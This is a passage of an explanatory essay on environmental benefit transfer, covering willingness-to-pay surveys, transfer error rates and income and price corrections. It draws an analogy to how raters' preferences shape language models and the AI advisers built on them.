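# Applying one population's values to another: what benefit transfer research implies for AI advisers

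## Using one population's values for another: valuation surveys and language models

Benefit transfer is the use of a value that economists measured in one population for another population that nobody surveyed. The European Commission used it around 2010 to estimate what stronger environmental protection would be worth to 17 countries near the European Union's borders. These included Armenia, Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine, according to IEEP (2022), an environmental policy institute that took part in the project. One of the benefits was cleaner rivers and lakes. Because there were so many countries to cover, Bassi, ten Brink and colleagues (2011), in *Benefit Assessment Manual for Policy Makers*, started from a 2007 British survey.

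In Bassi and colleagues' method, the analyst sorts a country's waters by quality and sets a target of 85 per cent reaching "good" ecological status by 2020. A country where 20 per cent already qualify would gain 65 percentage points. An equation based on the British survey predicts what local households would pay for that gain, given their incomes and other local conditions. A shortcut is to multiply the number of people who would benefit by a suitable figure from elsewhere. Earlier studies of EU enlargement had done something similar with lengths of river. Bassi and colleagues present the results as orders of magnitude, mainly useful for showing policymakers that a benefit exists and is large.

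The British households in this case are the study population, the people whose values were measured. The households in Ukraine or Georgia are the policy population, the people to whom the analyst applies those values. Developers of language models do something similar when they collect some people's judgements about which answers are good, train a model on them, and release it to users in many other countries. How much they can learn from the economists depends on what each field measures and what it transfers from one population to another.

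### What a valuation survey measures

The value in question is willingness to pay (WTP), the most money a person would give up to get a stated change. Let V(I, p, Q) be the highest level of satisfaction a household can reach with income I when market prices are p and the river's quality is Q. If quality rises from Q₀ to Q₁, the household's WTP is the sum that solves

V(I, p, Q₀) = V(I − WTP, p, Q₁)

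With the cleaner river and less money, the household is exactly as well off as before. In the equation, WTP depends on income, prices, how dirty the river was to begin with, and the shape of V, which reflects tastes. Two populations can differ in any of these, so one population's WTP might not apply well to the other.

Agencies want the answer in money so that they can compare it directly with costs and other effects already measured in money, according to the UK government's guidelines on value transfer. Clean rivers have no market price, so some economists infer WTP from behaviour, such as what anglers spend on travel or how much more people pay for a house by a clean lake. Others use stated preference surveys, which infer values from answers about hypothetical choices or payments. In a contingent valuation survey, respondents say whether their household would pay a given yearly sum for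 a described improvement, or state the most it would pay. In a choice experiment, respondents choose between packages that differ in several features, including price.

The analyst then fits a statistical model in which each feature adds to or subtracts from a package's appeal. If adding €10 to the price deters people exactly as much as a one-step improvement in water quality attracts them, that step is worth €10 to them. The analyst needs the price to convert choices into sums of money, and preference data for language models usually don't include one.

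### Why agencies borrow values

Analysts usually transfer values because they lack the time or money for an original study, according to *The Benefit-Transfer Challenges* by Boyle, Kuminoff and colleagues. Even rich countries have large gaps in their valuation research. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Practical tools for value transfer in Denmark* (2007), a guide by the economist Ståle Navrud, lists 17 Danish valuation studies on the goods the agency cared about most. Nearly half of them concern forests, and only one concerns surface water quality. Navrud advises analysts to look first to the other Nordic countries, then to the rest of Europe and finally to the US, because he expects values to transfer better between places with similar cultures and institutions.

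That can still leave very few studies to choose from. In Navrud's worked example, restoring the Skjern river in Denmark was expected to bring more ducks and therefore better hunting. No Nordic study of duck hunting existed. The closest was a Swedish survey of people who hunt small game in the mountains, which put the value of a day's hunting at 82 kronor.

Analysts transfer values in two main ways. Unit transfer moves a single number, usually a mean, with or without a simple correction. In a hypothetical example, if British households would pay an average of £30 a year and the policy country has two million households, the uncorrected estimate is £60 million a year. Function transfer moves an equation that predicts value from characteristics such as income, and the analyst fills in the policy population's characteristics. The EU enlargement studies used unit transfer, while the main method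 in the manual by Bassi and colleagues is function transfer.

The practice is older than the research on it. Navrud traces it to a 1975 estimate of the value of recreation that a hydroelectric project in Hells Canyon would destroy, and to the US Forest Service, which gathered recreation values on a large scale for its 1980 planning assessment. He considers these early transfers uncritical. Demand for transfers grew after 1981, when President Reagan's Executive Order 12291 barred federal regulations unless their potential benefits outweighed their potential costs.

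Benefit transfer became a research subject in its own right in 1992, with a special issue of the journal *Water Resources Research*. Boyle and colleagues recall that economists were already asking how accurate the original valuation studies were, and a transfer based on an inaccurate figure was unlikely to be more accurate. Some articles in the issue worked through examples, while others tried equations in place of single numbers or pooled many recreation studies in one regression (a meta-analysis). Guidelines that the US Environmental Protection Agency published in 2000 drew on two of the articles. They say that the good, the starting conditions, the size of the change and the affected population should all resemble those in the original study. Researchers have since tested many transfers, and Navrud puts the average error at 25 to 40 per cent. But Boyle and colleagues found no agreement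 on what makes two sites or populations similar enough, and the same question arises with language models.

### How raters' judgements shape a language model

A language model first learns to predict how a text continues. Developers then train it further because, as *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) points out, skill at prediction does not make a model useful or safe. In the standard procedure, people read two or more responses to the same prompt and say which is better. The developer uses these judgements, called preference data, to train a separate reward model that scores responses. The language model then writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

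The usual link between scores and judgements is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Raters should prefer a response that scores one point above another about 73 per cent of the time. Training sets the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Economists fit closely related formulas to data from choice experiments. If the raters like long and cautious answers, those answers get higher scores, and every later user receives more of them.

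Some newer methods train directly on the preference data without a separate reward model. Others replace human raters with AI judges. Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences in their place. They also see researchers moving from human annotators to synthetic data. This shift makes it harder to tell whose preferences the model has learned, since the judge is often a model that earlier raters helped to train.

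### Where the raters live

Published datasets give some idea of who the study population is. One of the best documented is PRISM, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). Its 1,500 participants were English speakers recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They described themselves and their values in a survey in late 2023, and 1,396 of them went on to talk with a selection of 21 language models and rate the responses.

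The participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38, but four in five lived in just nine: the US (25.7 per cent), the UK (22.7 per cent), South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Chile, Israel and Canada. None lived in India, China, Nigeria or Brazil. Almost all the participants living in Africa were in South Africa, because every eligible African worker on Prolific lived there. Only the US and UK samples matched the census, and only on age, gender and ethnicity. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample as a whole leans white, Western and educated.

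Earlier datasets drew on far fewer places. Kirk and colleagues compiled developers' reports of where their raters lived. The 28 people who gave more than 80 per cent of the feedback for an early Anthropic assistant all lived in the US, and the raters for a DeepMind model all lived in the UK. By contrast, of the OpenAI labellers who answered a questionnaire, 22 per cent lived in the Philippines, 22 per cent in Bangladesh and 17 per cent in the US.

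*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced a later dataset, Community Alignment, which covers the US, India, Brazil, France and Italy. The paper describes it as the largest open-source preference dataset at the time and the first multilingual one. The dataset includes groups balanced on age, gender and ethnicity in each country, but not on education or political leaning. Five countries is still a small study population for a model with users nearly everywhere.

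Kirk and colleagues also ran something close to a transfer test within single countries. They drew random groups of participants, let each group choose its favourite model by average rating, and measured how other people rated that model. In the US, all-male groups tended to choose models that the whole sample rated lower than the choices of mixed groups. The choices of groups of white participants did somewhat better for the population as a whole but worse for non-white participants.

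### The correspondence, and where it may fail

The two practices line up roughly as follows.

| Benefit transfer | Language models |
|---|---|
| Study population: the people who answered the survey | The raters who supplied the preference data |
| Policy population: the people to whom the agency applies the values | Users elsewhere whom the model advises |
| Unit transfer: the same number for everyone | One shared model for everyone |
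| Function transfer: an equation with the policy population's characteristics filled in | A model conditioned on characteristics of the user |

The last row describes the newest practice. *PRISM-X* (2026), for example, reports experiments that used the PRISM data to fine-tune models to individual users. These data link each person's ratings to their demographics and stated values.

All this is an analogy, and it needs testing. Other writers have connected stated preference research with AI. A behavioural science post, the University of Stirling's *AI-megeddon*, argues that human feedback is a kind of survey and shares the known faults of surveys, in that answers shift with superficial changes of wording but respond too little to changes of substance. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, use economists' tests of survey answers to evaluate models acting as advisers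 to a household. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) infers WTP from models' choices. None of these works examines how far values differ between the raters' population and the users', and nobody seems to have applied benefit transfer's error rates directly to AI alignment.

One possible flaw in the analogy is the unit of measurement. WTP is a sum of money with a true zero, so a transferred value can meaningfully be described as 40 per cent too high. Reward scores have no true zero, because adding 100 to every score leaves the choices predicted by the Bradley–Terry formula unchanged. But it changes every percentage error computed from the scores, so the economists' percentages cannot be applied directly to reward scores.

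Ratings from different people are also hard to put on one scale. PRISM's participants moved a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as 1 to 100, and one person's 70 may be another's 50. Kirk and colleagues suggest in hindsight that a willingness-to-pay question might have made the ratings more comparable. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), labellers ranked responses and then stated what they would pay to move from the worse one to the better one, though no money changed hands. These amounts are still not fully comparable, because willingness to pay depends on income. A reward model that used them without adjustment would tend to give richer raters more weight.

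The analogy may also fail because an AI adviser, meaning a language model that recommends a choice on a person's behalf, is already talking to the person whose values matter. It can ask about their income and priorities, or what the improvement would be worth to them. An environment agency, by contrast, borrows a number because it cannot question every household in Ukraine. Where asking works, borrowed values matter only for what the adviser assumes before it asks.

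It is less clear how often asking the user works. In PRISM, the qualities that participants called important in the survey correlated only weakly with their judgements in actual conversations, so a stated priority is an imperfect guide to what the same person will prefer. The adviser can also mishandle what it learns. In one test in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, a description of the user alone made a model pick the cheapest option every time, regardless of the alternatives. And many users will never be asked, because whether an adviser asks or just answers depends partly on what raters rewarded.

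## How large the errors are when values are moved between populations

Navrud's average error of 25 to 40 per cent comes from cases where economists transferred a value to people they had already surveyed. Comparing the transferred value with the survey result shows how wrong the economists would have been if they had relied on the transfer alone. They call this a convergent validity test, because two ways of estimating the same value ought to give similar results.

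### How the test works

Suppose two towns each lie near a polluted lake. Researchers survey both towns, ideally with the same questionnaire in the same month, and estimate what the average household in each would pay for the same improvement. They then pretend that the second town's survey is missing and predict its value from the first town's, by unit transfer or function transfer. Finally they compare the prediction with the survey they set aside. Johnston, Rolfe and colleagues (2015), in *Benefit Transfer of Environmental and Resource Values*, a handbook for researchers and practitioners, give the usual formula, which without its sign is

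transfer error = |transferred value − measured value| / measured value × 100

The error is calculated as a percentage of the value measured in the receiving population, so it depends on the direction of the transfer. If households in one town would pay €50 a year and households in another €100, applying the €50 to the second town gives an error of 50 per cent, while applying the €100 to the first gives an error of 100 per cent, although the difference is €50 in both cases.

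Moving the higher of two populations' values gives a larger percentage error than moving the lower one, and this imbalance grows with the gap between them. If one value is k times the other, moving the lower value gives an error of 1 − 1/k, and moving the higher value gives k − 1. For k = 10, these are 90 and 900 per cent. If both values are positive, an underestimate is always below 100 per cent, but an overestimate has no upper limit. Using the logarithm of the ratio would make the errors the same size in both directions, but the main reviews report percentages.

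A single study can yield many transfer errors because each pair of sites gives two, one in each direction, so a study of ten sites can yield 90.

### What a thousand errors look like

Kaul, Boyle and colleagues (2013), in *What can we learn from benefit transfer errors?*, gathered 1,071 transfer errors from 31 studies and found a median of 39 per cent. According to their presentation slides, the mean was 172 per cent and the largest error was 7,496 per cent.

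*How Can We Reduce the Errors from Benefits Transfer?* (Colombo and Hanley, 2008), which used a choice experiment to value landscape features, reports the largest error, 7,496 per cent. For an error that large, the transferred value must be about 76 times the measured one, which happens most easily when the measured value is close to zero. If people in one place would pay 10p for something and an analyst transfers a value of £7.60, the error is 7,500 per cent, though the difference is only £7.50.

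Kaul and colleagues also calculated the figures without outliers, using a standard rule that excludes any error exceeding the upper quartile by more than one and a half times the distance between the quartiles. This removed 146 errors, or 14 per cent of the total. Among the remaining 925, the median was 33 per cent and the mean only 42 per cent. The outliers therefore averaged about 1,000 per cent and accounted for nearly four fifths of all the error in the dataset. They barely affect the median because it depends only on how many errors lie on each side of it.

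If households would pay £20 a year for a cleaner river, an agency making a median-sized error would estimate that they would pay about £28 or £12. With an error typical of the outliers, it would estimate around £220, and might then approve a charge on their water bills several times what the cleaner river is worth to them. The agency would not know about the error, because in a real transfer there is no second survey to check the estimate against.

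This tail never includes populations that value the river far more than the study population did. If households in such a population would pay £200 and the agency estimates £20, the error is 90 per cent, which looks small beside 1,000 per cent. Yet the agency may reject a project worth ten times what it believed. Percentage errors therefore make it easy to overlook people whose values a transfer has badly understated.

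Some of the extreme errors come from transfers that no careful analyst would attempt. Johnston and colleagues point out that researchers often compare every pair of sites they have, including pairs with little in common. They cite a study of forest values in which Henrik Lindhjem and Navrud found a median error of 93 per cent when they transferred the average of the available studies, but 12 per cent when they transferred the best-matching study. Careful selection reduces extreme errors but does not eliminate them. The largest error with the best match was still 482 per cent.

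The handbook by Johnston and colleagues also pools errors, using 38 studies. Kaul and colleagues used many of the same studies, so the two reviews are not independent.

| Errors pooled | Number | Median | Mean | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaul and colleagues, all | 1,071 | 39% | 172% | 7,496% |
| Kaul and colleagues, without outliers | 925 | 33% | 42% | 172% |
| Johnston and colleagues, unit transfers | 1,792 | 45% | 140% | 7,496% |
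| Johnston and colleagues, function transfers | 756 | 36% | 65% | 929% |

### What goes with smaller errors

Kaul and colleagues ran regressions to see which features of a transfer went with smaller errors. Function transfers had smaller errors than unit transfers, by about 11 percentage points when outliers were excluded. Using data from several studies lowered the error by about 13 points, also with outliers excluded. Geographic similarity reduced errors in unit transfers, and contingent valuation produced smaller errors than other valuation methods.

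Errors were also about 24 points higher for transfers of a change in quality, such as clearer water, and lower for transfers of a change in quantity. A likely reason is that a hectare is the same everywhere, but people in two places may picture different things when they read about "good" water in a questionnaire.

These are associations across studies that differ in many other ways, and the pooled comparison of unit and function transfers is less reliable than it looks. Nearly half of the unit-transfer errors in the table by Johnston and colleagues come from two studies that contributed no function transfers. Johnston and colleagues do find that function transfers were usually more accurate where researchers tried both methods on the same data, but Bateman, Brouwer and colleagues (2011) found in *Making benefit transfers work* that simple averages can be more accurate between similar places.

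### One health survey in five countries

Most of these tests took place within a single country, but Ready, Navrud and colleagues (2004), in *Benefit transfer in Europe*, ran contingent valuation surveys in five European countries at the same time. Respondents said what they would pay to avoid particular episodes of ill health linked to air and water quality. Researchers can describe an episode by its symptoms, how long they last and how much they restrict a person's activities, so they can offer nearly the same good in every country, which is much harder to do with rivers.

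When Ready and colleagues used unit values from other countries to predict a country's willingness to pay, their predictions were off by 38 per cent on average. Johnston and colleagues report that the individual errors ranged from 20 to 81 per cent.

An error of 38 per cent is ordinary for transfers within countries. Navrud and Ready (2007), in *Environmental Value Transfer*, report that unit transfers between two very similar Norwegian lakes, close to each other, had errors of 25 to 45 per cent. They also report errors of 15 to 30 per cent in a survey on air quality in Strasbourg and the neighbouring German city of Kehl. They conclude that crossing a border did not make errors markedly larger, but they had only two cross-border studies, both from western Europe. The results only weakly support applying British values to Georgia or Armenia, as the European Commission's project did.

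Ready and colleagues found that respondents in some countries were consistently willing to pay more than those in others, and that measurable differences in individual characteristics did not explain this. Correcting the transferred values for income, health status and other demographic measures did not reduce the error, and neither did function transfer, which uses the same information more systematically.

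Navrud and Ready mention that populations can also differ in preferences, environmental conditions, culture and institutions, none of which an income correction can capture. Institutions could easily matter for health. Someone with free treatment and full sick pay loses less money from a week ill in bed than someone without them, and may be willing to pay less to avoid it. Respondents may also have understood the translated questions differently.

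The problem also arises outside Europe and with harms more serious than minor illnesses. *A Comparison of Willingness to Pay to Prevent Child Maltreatment Deaths* reports the results of the same survey in Ecuador and the US. The respondent's country still predicted willingness to pay after the researchers controlled for individual characteristics that they expected to matter, and they suggest that countries might do better to run their own surveys. A language model that adjusts its advice only for a user's age, income and education could miss the same kind of difference.

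### Where the errors come from

Rosenberger and Stanley (2006), in *Measurement, generalization, and publication*, trace inaccurate transfers to three sources.

The original study already contains measurement error. Some of it is chance, because researchers question a sample, and some comes from their choices of questions and statistical models. The wording of the payment question alone can matter more than the place. José Santos, in a chapter of Navrud and Ready's book, compared ways of valuing a conservation scheme for the landscape of the Pennine Dales in northern England. The original survey there implied a value of about £112 a year per visiting household. Earlier studies that asked people to name the most they would pay averaged about £21, a transfer error of 82 per cent. Those that asked for a yes or no to a stated sum averaged about £69, an error of 39 per cent. Santos judged question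 format to be the most important single factor behind the differences between transfers.

Generalisation error arises when analysts apply a value to a place or population that nobody studied. Rosenberger and Stanley say that it shrinks as the two places become more alike. It can also depend on the unit of measurement. Johnston and Zawojska (2020), in *Relative Versus Absolute Commodity Measurements in Benefit Transfer*, give the example of a 200-acre marsh where a policy affects 20 acres, or 10 per cent. Within that marsh, the choice between acres and percentages often makes no difference.

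Suppose households there would pay $20, and an analyst wants to value 20 acres of a 2,000-acre marsh elsewhere. At $1 an acre, the value is again $20. At $2 per percentage point, it is $2, because 20 acres are only 1 per cent of the larger marsh. The original survey is consistent with both calculations, so the analyst has to guess whether people care about the number of acres or the share of the marsh.

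The third source of error is publication selection, because researchers and journals choose what to publish for reasons that may not suit the people who later borrow the numbers. Johnston and colleagues note that editors may prefer statistically significant results that fit the conventional view, and that most journals in the field favor new methods over new values. Researchers also tend to study places that already attract attention. If they value whitewater rafting only on famous rivers, a transfer will overstate its value on ordinary ones. One estimate cited in the handbook is that published values would exaggerate the worth of a generic American wetland fourfold.

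Convergent validity tests are poorly suited to detecting this bias because they require surveys at both the site a value comes from and the site it is applied to. They therefore exclude any wetland that nobody thought worth surveying.

### The measured value is also an estimate

Researchers calculate transfer error as if the second survey's estimate were the true value. But that estimate also comes from a sample, so repeating the survey would give a somewhat different result. Rosenberger and Stanley have pointed out that even a flawless transfer would miss the measured value, typically by the square root of the sum of the two estimates' variances.

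Suppose two populations have the same average WTP of €100, and each survey estimates it with a standard error of €15. The difference between the two estimates then has a standard error of √(15² + 15²), or about €21. If the sampling errors follow a normal distribution, the average gap between the estimates, ignoring its sign, is about €17. Researchers would therefore report an average transfer error of around 17 per cent, even though the transferred estimate is as accurate, on average, as the local one. With standard errors of €30 they would report about a third, not far below the median Kaul and colleagues found.

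So part of that 39 per cent is noise, and we can't tell how much from the pooled median. Statistical tests give a partial answer. Johnston and colleagues counted 869 tests of whether a transferred value equalled the measured one, and researchers rejected equality in 55 per cent of them. In those cases, chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

The other 45 per cent are not necessarily good transfers. A small survey has such wide margins of error that almost any value falls inside them, while a large, precise survey can lead researchers to reject a transfer that is only slightly off. Navrud and Ready therefore separate validity, which requires that the two values be statistically identical, from reliability, which requires that the difference be small. Across the studies in the handbook, the share of rejected tests had a correlation of only 0.26 with the typical size of the error.

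Noise inflates the measured error, but a flaw common to both surveys can hide error. Suppose respondents in both places overstate what they would pay by the same factor b. Then

|b × transferred − b × measured| / (b × measured) = |transferred − measured| / measured

and the exaggeration cancels out. The test could come out perfectly while both values were double what anyone would hand over. Kaul and colleagues' slides set transfer errors beside a 2005 meta-analysis by Murphy and colleagues of the errors in stated preference surveys themselves, which had a median of 35 per cent and a mean of 160 per cent. Both figures are close to those for benefit transfer. A transferred value can carry the survey's own bias as well as the error from moving it, and the two may add up or partly offset each other. For comparison, the slides give an average error of 11 per cent for appraisals of commercial property,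 where a sale eventually provides a price to check against. WTP for a cleaner river never gets such a check.

### Newer reviews

Reviews since 2018 have concentrated on how to carry out transfers, and none seems to have replaced the pooled error rates from 2013 and 2015. The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* (2018) notes that transfers are meant to make valuation quicker and more widely used, yet doing them competently takes expert judgement and, according to some commentators, as much technical skill as original research. *Guidance to Enhance the Validity and Credibility of Environmental Benefit Transfers* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2021) sets out recommended practice and acknowledges that what the academic literature recommends can conflict with what is practical.

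Researchers conducting new surveys in several countries still find it hard to explain why values differ between them. *Valuing a Reduction in the Risk of Chronic Kidney Disease* reports a pooled value and a separate value for each country surveyed. It recommends the separate values for policy because preferences about health risks are likely to vary between countries in ways the study cannot fully control for. It also offers its results for benefit transfer to countries it did not survey, where no such local value exists.

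## Adjusting values for income and prices

A household in a poor country cannot pay what a household in a rich one would pay for the same cleaner river or safer road. Analysts therefore often scale a transferred value by income before they use it. Ready and colleagues found that this did not help in their five-country health survey, but leaving a value unchanged is hard to defend when one population has a tenth of the other's income. The usual formula is

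V_policy = V_study × (Y_policy / Y_study)^e

V_study is the value measured in the study population, and the two Y terms are the average incomes of the two populations. The exponent e is the income elasticity of willingness to pay (WTP), the percentage change in WTP that goes with a one per cent change in income. If e is 0, income makes no difference and the formula reduces to an uncorrected unit transfer. If e is 1, people at every income level would give up the same share of their income. If e is below 1, poorer people would give up a larger share than richer people, and if it is above 1, a smaller share.

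Economists use the formula most often for the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is willingness to pay for a small cut in the risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. If people would pay an average of $700 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, the VSL is $700 / 0.0001, or $7 million. The name misleads many readers. *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe, 2019) explains that the VSL is a rate of exchange between money and small risks, not the price of preventing a certain death.

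Suppose an analyst transfers a VSL of $7 million from a country where the average income is $50,000 to one where it is $5,000. In the first country, that VSL means people would pay an average of $700, or 1.4 per cent of a year's income, to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 10,000. The VSL for the second country depends heavily on the income elasticity, e.

| Elasticity | Transferred VSL | Payment for a 1-in-10,000 cut in risk | Share of a $5,000 income |
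|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $7 million | $700 | 14% |
| 0.5 | $2.2 million | $221 | 4.4% |
| 1 | $0.7 million | $70 | 1.4% |
| 1.5 | $0.22 million | $22 | 0.4% |

Raising the elasticity e from 0.5 to 1.5 divides the result by ten because the incomes differ by a factor of ten. In general, changing e by 1 changes the result by a factor equal to the ratio of the two incomes. An analyst who is unsure whether e is 0.5 or 1.5 is therefore unsure of the result by a factor of two if one country has twice the income of the other, and by a factor of fifty if it has fifty times the income.

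The choice of elasticity can greatly change a global estimate. *The global COVID-19 mortality cost report card* estimates the cost of pandemic deaths from 2020 to 2022 at $29.4 trillion with an elasticity of 1. Using the American VSL for every country, which amounts to an elasticity of 0, raises the estimate to $75.8 trillion. Whether governments should value lives by income at all is a moral question, and estimates of the elasticity can't settle it.

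### Where the elasticities come from

Researchers usually estimate e by collecting many published VSLs and fitting a straight line to their logarithms:

ln(VSL) = a + e × ln(income) + other factors

The slope of the line is the elasticity. Some of the VSLs come from stated preference surveys. Others come from wages, because employers generally have to pay more for dangerous work. If workers accept an additional 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year for an extra $900, their choices imply a VSL of $9 million.

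The largest recent analysis is the OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* (2025), which uses 3,870 estimates from 276 studies in 49 countries. Its main models give elasticities of about 1.0 to 1.1, and the simplest gives 1.11, with a confidence interval from 0.67 to 1.55. At the ends of that interval, the $7 million in the example becomes $1.5 million or $0.2 million, so the pooled estimate still leaves a sevenfold range.

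The result also comes almost entirely from comparisons between countries. When the OECD looked only at how VSL and income changed over time within each country, the estimate was 1.6, with a confidence interval from −1.5 to 4.8, which rules out very little. Rich and poor countries differ in much besides income, including health care, life expectancy and attitudes to risk. A slope fitted across countries can include the effects of some of these differences as well as the effect of income.

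Few valuation studies report their respondents' incomes, so the OECD used GDP per head instead. GDP per head is a crude measure of what a typical household can spend. In OECD countries, the median household's disposable income is generally 10 to 20 per cent below the mean.

The OECD's elasticity estimates are less clear when the countries are split by income. Among high-income countries they run from −0.6 to 1.5 and most are statistically insignificant, while among low- and middle-income countries they run from 1.16 to 2.14 and are significant. Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, found a similar pattern in 953 estimates from wage studies, with an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 within the US and just above 1 elsewhere.

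Elasticity is plausibly higher among the poor because, as Robinson and colleagues point out, people with low incomes have to spend a larger share on necessities, which leaves proportionally less for small reductions in risk. But there is very little direct evidence. Robinson and colleagues found only 26 VSL studies conducted in the 172 countries that had been low- or middle-income at some time in the previous 20 years, and several of those studies had serious limitations. In Viscusi and Masterman's data, the only countries outside the high-income group were India and Pakistan. Viscusi and Masterman also conclude that researchers outside the US tend to treat American values as a guide to what a reasonable result looks like, so the studies are not fully independent of one another.

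Repeating a survey in the same country should give cleaner evidence, but the few attempts disagree. The OECD cites a 2005 Chinese survey and its repeat in 2016, which together implied an elasticity of 3. Two identical surveys in the Czech Republic, five years apart, implied 0.77. Both estimates assume that income caused all of the change in WTP. If Chinese respondents also became more concerned about safety for other reasons, the true elasticity is lower than 3.

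### What agencies do with the uncertainty

The OECD recommends an elasticity of 1. It also advises checking results with 0.5 when extrapolating to a high-income country and with 1.5 for a low- or middle-income one. For Luxembourg, the recommended elasticity gives a VSL of $19.2 million and the alternative gives $12.1 million. For Tanzania, the figures are about $240,000 and $127,000.

The World Health Organization has made the same central choice in its interim method. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (Pega, Momen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the method and uses it to estimate a VSL for 182 countries. The method starts from the American VSL, which is 156 times American income per head. With an elasticity of 1, that ratio is the same everywhere, so each country's VSL is 156 times its income per head. Pega, Momen and colleagues acknowledge that the right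 elasticity becomes more uncertain as incomes fall.

Plausibility checks can narrow the range a little. Robinson and colleagues note that Americans would pay close to $1,000 for a 1-in-10,000 cut in risk, which in some countries is most or all of a person's yearly income. An elasticity near 0 would therefore imply payments that people there could not make. *Economics in “Global Health 2035”* tests how larger elasticities change an estimate that people in low- and middle-income countries value an extra year of life at 2.3 times GDP per head. An elasticity of 1.5 lowers the figure to 0.6, and an elasticity of 2 lowers it to 0.2. People would then value a year of life at less than they would earn in it, which economists consider implausible. An elasticity of 1 is therefore a reasonable default for mortality risk, but mainly because the alternatives give implausible results, and nobody has measured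 the elasticity well in the places where it matters most.

Even with the correct elasticity, income would leave much of the difference in VSL between countries unexplained. The OECD's recommended VSL is $8.5 million for the US and $8.4 million for the European Union, although GDP per head is considerably higher in the US. Scaling the American figure by income would have put the European one well below what European studies found. The OECD also calculates separate starting values for richer and poorer countries, which creates a jump at the boundary. A country with a GDP per head of $13,485 gets a VSL of $1.7 million if it counts as high-income and $1.1 million if it doesn't. The OECD suggests averaging the two values in such cases. It also accepts that a country with good studies of its own may do better to use those.

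### The elasticity depends on the good

An elasticity of 1 for the risk of death may not apply to rivers or forests. In *Global Evidence on the Income Elasticity of Willingness to Pay*, Drupp, Turk and colleagues (2025) collected 735 pairs of average income and average WTP from 396 contingent valuation studies of ecosystem services, such as clean water, flood protection and places for recreation. They estimate an elasticity of 0.59 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.72). Unlike the OECD, they used survey respondents' incomes.

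If British households would pay £30 a year for a cleaner river, the formula with an elasticity of 0.59 gives £7.70 for households with a tenth of the income. With the elasticity of 1 that the OECD recommends for mortality, it gives £3. An analyst who wrongly used the mortality elasticity for the river would cut the estimate by more than half.

Estimates also vary considerably around the average of 0.59. By type of service, they range from 0.43 for water purification to 0.87 for spiritual and religious values, though the margins of error overlap and Drupp and colleagues see little difference between services. Regional estimates are further apart, at 0.28 in Asia and about 0.8 in Europe and Africa. In the Americas, Drupp and colleagues could not distinguish the elasticity from zero. For the river, an elasticity of 0.28 gives £15.70 and one of 0.8 gives £4.75.

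Drupp and colleagues also found weak evidence that the elasticity rises with income. It was 1.91 in the richest quarter of their sample and 0.67 in the poorest, the opposite of the pattern for mortality. The estimate for the richest quarter is imprecise, and the elasticity barely differed between the richer and poorer halves of the sample. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the elasticity is generally higher for the poor.

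No single income correction applies to every value. The income elasticity differs between goods, and probably between regions and income levels. An elasticity measured across people within one country may also differ from one measured across countries. *The Monetary Valuation of Lifetime Health Improvement and Life Expectancy Gains*, a Turkish study, found elasticities below 1 within Turkey and warns against using such domestic figures directly for transfers between countries with very different incomes.

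### Correcting for prices

Prices differ between countries as well as incomes, so the same sum of money buys more in some countries than in others. Purchasing power parity (PPP) is an exchange rate that equalises what money buys in two countries. In 2020 one Polish zloty bought about 1.7 Danish kroner on the currency market. But goods that cost 27 zloty in Poland cost about 100 kroner in Denmark, so the PPP rate was about 3.7 kroner to the zloty. According to Robinson and colleagues, the choice between market and PPP rates often matters little among rich countries but can change the results substantially for poor ones.

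Wiśniewska, Bille and colleagues (2026), in *Can International Benefit Transfer in Cultural Economics Produce Reliable Estimates?*, tested both corrections on theatre. They used surveys of what people in Denmark and Poland would pay in taxes each year to keep their country's publicly funded theatres running as they were. Danes would pay an average of 218 kroner and Poles 47 zloty. They then predicted each country's value from the other's in five ways.

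| Method | Predicted for Denmark | Error | Predicted for Poland | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit transfer at the market exchange rate | 79 kroner | 64% | 124 zloty | 163% |
| Unit transfer adjusted for income, e = 1 | 333 kroner | 53% | 31 zloty | 35% |
| Unit transfer at the PPP rate | 174 kroner | 20% | 56 zloty | 19% |
| Function transfer at the market exchange rate | 112 kroner | 50% | 71 zloty | 45% |
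| Function transfer at the PPP rate | 211 kroner | 6% | 48 zloty | 3% |

(For the two function transfers, the researchers compared the predictions with slightly different measured values, 224 kroner and 49 zloty.)

Correcting for prices did better than correcting for income, which overshot in both directions because it adjusted for prices and real income together. Danish incomes are higher at market exchange rates partly because Danish prices are higher, so scaling by those incomes already corrects for prices. It also adjusts for the full remaining gap in real income, because the researchers assumed an income elasticity of 1. They chose 1 as a neutral benchmark because there were no solid estimates for theatre.

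The measured Danish value of 218 kroner lies between the 174 predicted from prices alone and the 333 predicted from prices and the full income gap. Willingness to pay for theatre therefore seems to rise with real income, but less than proportionally. An income elasticity of 1 was too high here, as it would be for most of the ecosystem services that Drupp and colleagues studied.

The errors of 3 and 6 per cent are among the lowest in benefit transfer research, but they depend on an assumption about how to make two different surveys comparable. The 2020 Danish survey asked people for the most they would pay, either in their own words or by choosing an amount from a card. The 2018 Polish survey was a choice experiment in which respondents chose between keeping theatres as they were and accepting cuts of 25 or 50 per cent in return for lower taxes. This measures willingness to accept, the compensation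 people would want for a loss, which is usually much more than they would pay to gain the same thing.

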